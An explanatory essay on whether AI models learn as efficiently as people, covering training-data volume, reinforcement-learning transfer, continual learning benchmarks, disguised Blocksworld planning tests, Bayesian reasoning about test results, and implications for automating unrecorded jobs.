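The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He doubts that they have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. Companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit experts for one skill at a time. For example, they recruit people to turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning.

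Models then practise through reinforcement learning, which works only if they sometimes succeed. A common method compares several attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts teaches nothing is

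q^G + (1 − q)^G

If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 43%. If it succeeds on 0.1%, the chance is 99%. A model that almost never succeeds therefore needs help before it can learn much from practice. Experts can supply worked examples, or break the task into parts so that the model gets credit for partial success.

Models learn slowly even from useful practice. A pass-or-fail verdict gives a model at most one bit of information, even if the model wrote thousands of words to get it. In pre-training, by contrast, every token gives the model something to learn from. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* emphasises this difference.

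Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, adds the example of Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models. Each environment takes an engineer about a week to build and fixes a single failure noticed in a leading model. Reed argues that if practice made models better in general, developers wouldn't need to fix weaknesses one at a time.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng describes similar work in *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General*. To improve a model in a narrow area of healthcare or finance, researchers find or generate a lot of text about that area, then clean the text, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. Ng points out that people can do a wider range of things after much less reading and practice. He still expects this piecemeal work to keep progress rapid.

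The trade in expert data shows that the data is useful, but not that models would perform badly without it. A developer might pay a lot to make a model's legal filings correct 97% of the time instead of 90%, even if the model had learned the basics from ordinary books.

### Two hundred million words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, this comes to

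2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

He rounds this to 200 million and compares it with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train a frontier model. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. A token is often part of a word, but correcting for that would shrink these ratios by only about a quarter.

The ratio leaves out everything people learn by looking, listening and touching. Patel estimates that including the senses brings a person's total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which cuts the ratio to between 100 and 10,000. A full count would also add the images and audio used to train the model. Patel doubts that sensory data makes people intelligent, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Research on people born blind supports him, though they still learn from touch, sound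 and movement.

The comparison also leaves out evolution. Some defenders of models say that hundreds of millions of years of natural selection were the human equivalent of pre-training, so a newborn has a huge head start. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values (two bits), which comes to roughly 750 megabytes, while frontier models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely passed on a good way of learning.

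*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* estimates that evolution has optimised hundreds of millions of choices in the brain's design. If that is right, evolution explains why people learn from less data, but the estimate doesn't show that models learn as efficiently as people do.

### Would a bigger model need less data?

Brains may also learn from less because they are larger. Patel puts the human brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a frontier model at roughly 5 trillion weights. Larger models do learn more from the same text. The best-known formula for this comes from DeepMind's work in 2022 on a model called Chinchilla:

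L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of weights and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error no model could remove, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated from experiments.

Suppose a developer has divided a fixed computing budget between N and D in the best possible way. Making the model infinitely large would remove the middle term. The developer could then reach the same error with less data, by a factor of

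(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

DeepMind's estimates of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 give a factor of about 8.5, close to Patel's figure of 10. Increasing model size alone therefore can't close a gap of thousands to one.

However, the formula measures only how well a model predicts ordinary text. People are worse at this than models, so equal error is an odd standard for comparing the two. The formula doesn't measure how many examples a trained model needs to learn a new game.

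### Frozen skills

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a system with many skills doesn't have general intelligence if it learned them slowly and can't adapt them. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then played against copies of itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the game's top league.

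The essay deliberately exaggerates how much people practise by imagining a professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which comes to about 23 years of play. By its estimate, AlphaStar would still have needed more than 2,500 times as much. DeepMind's published training details suggest a figure nearer 13,000 years for self-play, which is still over 500 times the exaggerated human total.

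Some leading players suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because the same few hundred opponents kept playing it and learned how to beat it. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why adapting matters. A system with fixed skills might win a best-of-five match in an afternoon but lose a best-of-100 match spread over a month.

AlphaStar began without the general knowledge that a human player brings to the game, and people also learn slowly when they can't use what they already know. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game with ladders, keys and monsters. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't guess what they were for, the average time to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty.

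Current models already have much knowledge when they start a new task, so AlphaStar is a poor guide to how fast they learn. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than people to win unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, which would be hard to explain if it had only a fixed set of skills. The mathematical results of 2026 also refute the essay's claim that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field.

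### Thousands of subjects at once

Another reply to Patel is that his ratio compares a person who knows a few subjects well with a model that knows thousands. Suppose a model's training data is divided equally among 10,000 subjects. With 100 trillion tokens, each subject gets 10 billion, which is 50 times the number of words a person encounters while growing up. With 10 trillion tokens, each subject gets five times the number of words a person encounters.

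The figure of 10,000 subjects is arbitrary, but the calculation shows that breadth could explain much of the gap. Breadth doesn't explain all of it, because a person's 200 million words have to cover everything she knows, including how to talk.

Patel accepts that slow learning doesn't have to matter commercially. An AI company can afford to train a model on all the public code on GitHub because one round of training serves billions of conversations, whereas nobody would train a human programmer who had to read that much code first.

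Defenders can also say that the fair comparison begins after training, since an adult learning something new also has years of earlier learning to draw on. Models do much better on that comparison, as Claude Opus 4.8's result at the linguistics olympiad shows.

*35 Thoughts* suggested in August 2025 that examples only help a model recall ideas from its training, citing models' failures on ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles. Models have since become good at those puzzles, so the earlier failures no longer support this view. But it is still possible that models learn quickly only when a new task combines familiar ideas.

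Patel replies that even a trained model needs too much data for each further skill. He says a model needs 100 professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person doesn't. This is a poor example, because GPT-5.4 could use Brainfuck and similar languages without further training, though it relied heavily on Python. His point is more convincing for skills that take months of practice, because that much experience may not fit into the text a model can work with at once.

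### Does practice at one task help with others?

If reinforcement learning improves general ability, a model that practises one task should get better at unrelated ones. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models in one text-based environment at a time and tested them in four others. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the larger model, which had 7 billion weights.

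| Trained on | Change on that task | Average change on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Answering questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting items, as in Minecraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household tasks | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Moving around a grid | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, practice raised scores by about 41 points on the practiced task and 3 points on other tasks. It helped other tasks most when they had something in common with the practiced one. Learning to search for answers, for example, raised the shopping score by 18 points. But practice on the grid task lowered the shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid environment lists the available actions at every step, and the model had come to depend on that list.

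*State2State* (2026) also found that practising human-written tasks in one text world helped models only a little in a related world. Practice at reaching many different states of the first world helped more, so the limited transfer may be partly due to what developers have models practise.

A much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, did better. It has a trillion weights, and Mehta and colleagues at Surge trained it on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. Its scores rose on all six outside programming tests, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On the test with the longest tasks, which can take hours, it solved 5 of 20, up from 1. Surge sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in showing that a small amount helps a lot. The tests also covered only programming, which the model already specialized in.

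The company's earlier work is a better test of transfer between fields. After the company trained a model on office work, with no programming tasks, the model's score on a programming test rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

The skills that transferred in the later experiment seem to have been good working habits. Before training, the model's typical failed attempt on one test still passed 86% of the checks on the new features. After training, the model more often covered every requirement and checked its own work. Habits like these would help in many jobs, but they wouldn't give a model local knowledge, such as what sells on a particular street.

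Several other studies suggest that practice mostly brings out abilities the model already has. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pre-training data, but very little in abstract logic, which is rarer. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), practice on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and programming almost as much as practice on mathematics did, though the model probably didn't learn its mathematics from the chat requests.

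Transfer between subjects also depends on which one the model practises. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested twelve pairings of a practised subject with a different one, and results in the second subject improved in nine. Practising mathematics helped in every other subject, but practising writing database queries made results in mathematics worse.

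Developers can also train models to get better at learning. *LatentGym* (2026) trained a small model on series of tasks. The tasks in each series shared a hidden rule, so the model could use what it learned from earlier tasks to do better on later ones. On hidden rules it hadn't met in training, it earned 55% more total reward than the original model and 26% more than a model trained on the tasks one at a time. The test used the same environments as the training, so this is only modest evidence of a general ability to learn. But it suggests a way for developers to improve learning without supplying data for every skill.

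### Keeping what is learned

Continual learning means improving through experience while keeping useful earlier knowledge. For example, a translator who has worked for the same client for a year no longer has to look up its preferences, and she can still translate for other clients.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes the process with a simple formula. Let θ be a model's weights, *s* the notes and other information stored outside them, and *e* its latest experience. An update *U* then produces new weights, new notes or both:

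(θ, s)_new = U(θ, s, e)

Most current agents change only *s*. Updating the weights after each job is risky because new learning can overwrite old learning, a problem that researchers identified in 1989 and call catastrophic forgetting. It isn't inevitable, since when Xi and colleagues trained their shopping model on crafting, its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. But that was planned training with a great deal of practice, which is different from learning from one day's work.

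A model loses what it learned in context when the session ends, so anything worth keeping has to be saved in notes. A full record may be too long for the model to reread, and a summary can omit a detail that turns out to matter later. Notes are also a poor way to store skills that people struggle to put into words. Brockman's view that where learning is stored is a minor detail holds only if notes work as well as changes to the weights.

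Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much systems with fixed weights gain from experience. The team ran each system twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every problem. It then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it gains 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. Comparing the system with itself separates what it learned from the ability it started with.

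In one task, a model answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have cryptic names. It should need fewer searches as it learns what the names mean. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, so some of what it has learned is no longer true. Models often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its full history in view. It gained 18.2% when it had to keep its own notepad instead. A specialised memory system called ACE cost the most to run but gained only 8.6%, so adding a memory system doesn't guarantee better learning. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and nobody knows what gain a perfect learner could achieve on these tasks, so we can't tell from these results how far models trail people.

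*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer office-style assignments, arranged in 120 series of five. A model has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and later ones build on earlier work. With feedback and a second try, Claude Opus 5 passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series, the best result of 17 combinations of model and harness. But in no runs did the model start each series without its accumulated knowledge, so the scores don't show how much it learned along the way.

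One advantage of notes over human memory is that agents can share them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that lessons stored by an agent running on one model also helped agents running on others. A company could give every agent the experience of its best one, which it can't do with employees. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less pessimistic than Patel about several obstacles to further progress. Even Patel thinks that AI which combined human-like learning with the ability to share what it learned would be far more powerful than today's models.

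### What should happen where there is no data at all?

Reed argues that better sample efficiency can't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. For example, people have written a great deal about negotiation, but few have recorded every step of a real negotiation. He compares learning such work from text about it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. The frozen-skills essay adds the examples of psychotherapy, where most sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, and factory work with obscure equipment.

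A person who starts one of these jobs also has no data about it at first and learns by doing it. The disagreement is therefore about how much on-the-job experience a model would need.

Suppose a food bank's coordinator fills shifts by telephone. She knows which volunteers say yes and then don't turn up, and which will come only if a friend does. She retires without writing any of this down or telling anyone. A model then takes over a random half of the volunteers, and a person new to the job takes over the rest. Nobody has made predictions about this exact case, so the table gives what each position seems to imply.

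| Position | First calls | After several hundred calls |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Sensible general advice, but poor guesses about these volunteers | Much less improvement than the person, unless a developer supplies far more examples |
| Frozen skills | Adequate only where the work resembles the training data | Trouble adapting when the volunteers or their habits change |
| Ng | Reasonable, but worse in unusual situations | Some improvement, over a narrower range of situations than the person's |
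| Reed | Convincing talk and poor results | Improvement only if the model can learn from what happens on real shifts |
| Near-human view | About as good as the person | About as good as the person, if the model can keep adequate records |

Both learners would be guessing on the first calls, so the tester should count how many calls each needs before it can reliably fill a shift. After a few hundred calls, half of the volunteers should leave and new ones join. A good learner would stop relying on what it knew about the people who left, but would still remember that someone who hesitates on the phone often doesn't turn up.

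## What would poor performance on such tasks change?

Suppose the food bank's model has made several hundred calls and still can't reliably fill a shift, while the person who took over the other volunteers now does it easily. Someone who thought models had near-human general intelligence should become less sure of it. How much less depends on how likely the model was to fail even if that view were true.

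### How much should one result count?

Bayes' rule gives the right size for such a change of mind. For a failed task, it is

P(view | failure) = P(failure | view) × P(view) / P(failure)

P(view) is how probable the near-human view seemed beforehand. P(failure | view) is the chance of a failure if the view is true, and P(failure) is the overall chance of a failure.

All the probabilities in this example are invented for illustration. Someone starts by giving the view a probability of 0.6. A model then attempts a clean task, meaning one that needs no sight, that nobody had recorded and that comes with a complete lesson. If the view is true, the model has a 0.15 chance of failing, through bad luck or a fault in the test. If the view is false, the chance is 0.6. After a failure, the probability of the view is

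(0.15 × 0.6) / (0.15 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.09 / 0.33 ≈ 0.27

An intelligent model might fail a visual task because it interprets images poorly. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.6 if frontier models have near-human general intelligence and 0.8 if they don't. A failure then lowers the probability that they do from 0.6 to only 0.36 / 0.68, or about 0.53.

| Task | Chance of failure if the view is true | Chance of failure if it is false | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
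|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Visual | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

How far a failure lowers belief in the view depends on how much more likely the failure is if the view is false than if it is true. Failing the clean task is four times as likely if the view is false, while failing the visual task is only a third more likely. About five independent visual failures would therefore lower belief as far as one clean failure does.

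With these numbers, success raises belief by nearly the same amount on both tasks, so the advantage of leaving out images is almost entirely that failure becomes more informative. With recorded tasks, it is success that is weak evidence, because the model may have memorised the answer. If a model would pass such a task with probability 0.95 when the view is true and 0.85 when it is false, a pass raises belief only from 0.6 to 0.63.

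Other people would choose different numbers. Repeated failures also add up this way only if they are independent, so ten failures in the same faulty harness provide little more evidence than one.

### A test that somebody named in advance

In June 2024, a researcher known as egg syntax asked in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post on the forum LessWrong, whether language models could think carefully, step by step, in situations that were new to them. If they couldn't, egg syntax argued, human-level AI was at least one major breakthrough away. The post lists some tests that could settle part of the debate over near-human general intelligence.

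The post gave three examples of problems that models failed but people should find fairly easy: rearranging blocks, scheduling trips and meetings, and solving ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. The author thought the disguised versions of the block problems were the strongest evidence that making models bigger wouldn't fix the weakness.

In Blocksworld, a solver moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have the blue one on the red. The solver lifts the red block, puts it on the table, lifts the blue block and puts it on the red. The disguised version has the same rules but different words, so one object can "feast" another. A solver who works from the rules should be able to solve both versions, but one who relies on familiar descriptions of stacking will solve only the plain one.

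Three months after the post, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) used 600 problems with three to five blocks to test o1-preview, a new OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. Llama 3.1 405B had the best earlier scores without a worked example.

| Model | Plain | Disguised | Disguised again with random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | Not reported |
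| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

The team added the random strings in case the original disguise was in o1-preview's training data. The lower score might mean that it was. But the team also changed the format of the questions, and random strings are hard to read, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Earlier models had scored zero on problems of this kind, so even 37.3% was a large improvement.

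*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (November 2024) called the result a reason to shift significantly towards thinking that models can reason generally. It raised the original post's 65% chance that current methods, with added tools, would lead to AI that could do original AI research to 80%. In odds, that is a move from about 1.9 to 1 up to 4 to 1, equivalent to judging the new evidence roughly twice as likely if current methods can get that far as if they can't. This seems a sensible size for the change, since moving five blocks is much easier than doing research.

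A later summary, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, calls the question "answered to my satisfaction" and gives an 80% chance that language models will become able to do most cognitive tasks as well as most people, provided progress continues as expected.

Later results support the change of mind. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 in plain form and 231 in disguised form. The best specialised planning program solved 234. GPT-5 relied more on familiar words, and its total fell from 205 to 152 when the tasks were disguised. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on easier tasks, including disguised ones, from the collection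 that Valmeekam's team used.

In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight kinds of disguised puzzle from their structure alone, for example by noticing that pushing boxes around a grid was the game Sokoban. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer tasks among these four kinds and seven fewer among the four it never recognised. Memory of familiar puzzles therefore explains little of its success, because otherwise the disguise should have done more harm on the kinds it never recognised.

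These results are better evidence about the post's question, whether models can reason in unfamiliar terms, than about whether they have near-human intelligence, because both teams compared models with planning programs instead of people. The planning program Fast Downward solved all 600 of the small problems in about a quarter of a second each, though it isn't considered generally intelligent.

### What else could explain a failure?

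In the calculation, an intelligent model had a 0.15 chance of failing a clean task. That figure has to cover every reason for failure other than a lack of intelligence, and it can easily be too low. If there is a 30% chance that the test harness is so bad that any model would fail, the chance of failure rises to 0.405 if the view is true and 0.72 if it is false. A failure then lowers belief in the view only to 0.46, instead of 0.27. Testers can therefore learn a lot by ruling out such problems before they draw conclusions from a low score.

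The simplest way to check whether the harness affects a model's score is to run the same model in a different one. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing the harness. Testers also need to decide how much help is fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports them and their cost. He rejects software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. This is a good rule, because a setting designed for all customers is unlikely to contain hints about one unfamiliar game.

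Awkward wording could well explain poor performance on disguised Blocksworld. According to the LessWrong post, phrases such as "pain object" are unnatural English, and people would find the random strings nearly incomprehensible too. Valmeekam and colleagues partly addressed this by giving models a key for translating the disguise back into ordinary words. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about a third of the plain ones. A better disguise would use invented nouns and verbs in normal sentences, such as "You may zarn a plimp only if no other plimp is on it." Volunteers should get the same sentences.

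Poor performance can result from a flawed question. One reader of the post found a scheduling problem that asked for a 14-day trip with 5 days in Bucharest, 4 in London and 7 in Reykjavik. Those add up to 16 days, so the plan works only if each of the two travel days counts for both cities. Another problem left out a travel time that its own solution needed. A model that failed these problems might have understood them as most people would. The post's author agreed and added a warning about that evidence. To avoid such mistakes, testers can ask volunteers to solve every problem from the written instructions alone and use a program to check that a solution exists.

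A model may also know how to do a task but make mistakes too often to finish it. This matters for forecasts because developers can probably make such mistakes less frequent, whereas giving a model an ability it lacks might require a new idea.

Testing longer versions of a task helps to distinguish the two. o1-preview solved 97.8% of Blocksworld problems that needed 2 to 16 steps, but only 23.6% of those that needed 20 to 40. Even if all the smaller problems had taken only two steps, a model with the same error rate per step should have completed about 64% of 40-step plans. So o1-preview must have made more errors per step on the larger problems. It may have lost track of the blocks or, as the researchers suspected, reached a limit on how long it could reason.

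The human baseline can also be misleading. If the volunteers enjoy puzzles, or if the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, an ordinary adult might "fail" along with the model. Testers should recruit adults at random, count all of them and pay for correct answers. A commenter on the second LessWrong post pointed out that people do remarkably badly on unfamiliar logic problems in psychology experiments, though the participants are often students with little reason to try hard.

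Volunteers may also have had years of useful practice. People stack objects from infancy, so a person who masters Blocksworld in two minutes has already practiced something similar. The tester can ask volunteers about related experience and check whether those with the least still do better than the model. Disguising the task for people as well removes much of this advantage, as it did in the video game with ladders and monsters.

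Reading a model's reasoning, when it is available, can help narrow down why the model failed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an ARC-AGI-3 game in which Claude Opus 4.7 found the correct way to rotate and place a piece, but then aimed for the wrong target and followed a progress bar that didn't exist. It had evidently read enough of the board to find the right move, so the text format is unlikely to be the main reason it failed. However, a model's account of its reasoning may be incomplete, so this evidence is most useful when combined with a change to the test.

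Successes need the same scrutiny. Claude Opus 5 did far better than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public while Anthropic was developing the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. When one game combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

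### When is it fair to change the test?

Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledged that o1-preview was a huge improvement but also proposed further standards: longer problems, impossible problems, cost and guaranteed correctness. In a footnote to the second post, the author described struggling not to jump up and down and yell about "the level of goalpost-moving". The complaint is fair about only some of these standards.

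Longer problems test the same ability as short ones, and a patient person with a pencil could solve many of them. Impossible problems are also fair, since someone who understands the rules should notice when no plan can work. The researchers made 100 problems unsolvable, and o1-preview correctly labeled 27% of them as unsolvable but produced a complete, useless plan for 54%. The researchers had also planned since 2022 to extend their benchmark beyond its original problems.

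A company choosing software should care about cost and whether plans are guaranteed to be correct, but these are separate from the question of intelligence. Running o1-preview on 100 problems cost about $42, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. No human planner can guarantee a correct plan, so a model's inability to do so has no bearing on whether it is as intelligent as a person.

The researchers also placed o1-preview in a new category, "large reasoning models", because OpenAI had trained it differently. This left their earlier conclusion about language models intact. But anyone who had read the earlier work as a forecast of what AI would soon be able to do could reasonably count that forecast as wrong.

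There is a similar dispute about the ARC tests. Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on ARC-AGI-3, told the newsletter Push to Talk in the spring of 2026 that solving it wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident AGI hadn't arrived as long as the test remained unsolved. Chollet had said much the same about the original puzzles, and egg syntax accused him of trying to "have it both ways".

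Bayes' rule supports part of each position. A failure can lower belief far more than a success raises it, so Donkers's two statements are compatible. But anyone who would lower their belief at all after a failure must, to be consistent, raise it after a success. In the clean-task example, belief falls to 0.27 with probability 0.33 and rises to 0.76 with probability 0.67, and the average weighted by those probabilities is the original 0.6.

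Donkers also made the bolder prediction that only a system built on a completely new principle would master the games, and that no large company would do it by spending more on computing. GPT-6 Astra mastered them in September. ARC Prize responded reasonably. It accepted that Astra had met the standard and called this meaningful progress, while repeating its earlier position that a high score wouldn't prove AGI. The reason Donkers gave for expecting failure was that current training methods only produce systems that recombine what they have memorised. That claim deserves much less confidence now than it did in the spring.

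In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt says that AGI will have arrived when we can no longer come up with problems that people can do and AI can't. Under this definition, replacing a solved test with a new one doesn't change the standard for AGI. But one odd problem could postpone AGI indefinitely, and no individual person would qualify, because everyone fails at something that other people can do. A better definition would require only that such problems be rare and hard to find.

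The pattern is much older than language models. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people dismiss an ability as mechanical as soon as a machine acquires it. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In that case the change was reasonable, because Deep Blue was a narrow system and its win showed that chess doesn't require general intelligence.

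A reason someone thinks of after losing an argument still deserves suspicion. One check is whether they also apply it to an AI's failures. Anyone who dismisses Deep Blue's victory because chess is a narrow skill shouldn't treat a language model's illegal chess moves as strong evidence against its general intelligence.

Defenders of models can also change the standard after seeing the results, by blaming the harness each time a model fails. They should say before the test which settings they consider fair. If they object to the harness afterwards, they should run the model again with the change they want.

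Both sides could avoid much of this by writing down how likely they think success is before anyone sees the result. One sceptic who commented on the first LessWrong post was reluctant to do so, because people had so often chosen bad tests, such as chess. That is a good reason not to promise a complete change of mind, but a sceptic can still say, for example, that a success would raise their belief from 10% to 20%. The researcher behind the posts later sought such commitments in *Numberwang*, which describes a small experiment where models had to discover hidden rules about lists of whole numbers. The results were ambiguous, and the researcher asked readers for predictions while a larger experiment was under way.

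### Which claims would fall?

The near-human view combines claims about breadth, speed of learning and likeness to human thinking, and a single failure rarely damages all three.

If a model can't learn the telephone card game from a complete lesson, that mostly weakens the claim about speed. It barely affects the claim about breadth, because a person can be very bad at cards and good at most other things. Only failure at most of a large and varied set of invented tasks would threaten the claim about breadth.

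A model might also reach the volunteers' level, but only after 300 hands instead of 30. That would be evidence against near-human speed of learning, but not against the argument of Chen and colleagues, who don't think speed matters. If the model matched the volunteers' scores and speed but made different mistakes, that would weaken only the claim about likeness to humans.

Many achievements would stand even if models did poorly on such tasks. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists two from November 2026. A mathematician at Anthropic announced that they and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about how prime numbers are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra used public sources to identify the creator of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. A model's failure to learn a card game wouldn't invalidate a proof it helped to find. But failures on clean tasks would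 weaken the inference that a model with such achievements can also do very different kinds of work.

Even a model that succeeded at these tasks, learning every invented game by telephone, would still misread pictures, and such misreadings caused most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### What would follow for automation?

These tasks matter most in practice for jobs that have left few records. *A Bear Case*, a set of forecasts about AI, predicts that reinforcement learning will make models reliable at particular tasks, but that they will "fall flat on their faces" elsewhere. It also predicts little progress beyond fields where answers are easy to check. The proofs of 2026 don't refute this, because a computer can check a proof. The worse models do on clean tasks, the more plausible the forecast becomes.

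If the forecast is right, companies will automate a job only after somebody has paid to record how people do it, so small occupations would be relatively safe from automation. Suppose, for illustration, that recording a job's know-how costs $20 million and automating the job saves $50,000 a year per worker. The savings would cover the cost in about a week for an occupation with 20,000 workers, but would take four years for one with 100, such as the people who schedule pilots for ships at a few difficult ports. Patel estimates that each skill needs at least hundreds of experts, which would make automating the smaller occupation harder still, because it doesn't have that many workers.

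If models can instead learn such work about as quickly as a new employee, the lack of records does little to protect it from automation. A model could listen to an experienced scheduler for a few weeks and then start taking calls. The size of an occupation would matter much less, so forecasters should expect automation to reach small and large occupations at more similar times. Legal responsibility and customers' preferences might still slow automation.

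The losses at AI-run shops fit the more cautious forecast, but they are weak evidence for it without a comparison to human managers running similar shops. Even strong evidence of failure would justify caution only for the next few years. One commenter on the first LessWrong post expected language models to help find a better kind of AI, which would then replace them. AI research is well recorded, and models are already good at choosing experiments in it, so they could help remove their own weakness at unrecorded work.

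Employers can also start recording jobs that now go unrecorded. If the food bank had recorded its coordinator's calls and each shift's attendance for a year before she retired, the model would have started with thousands of examples of how she did her job.
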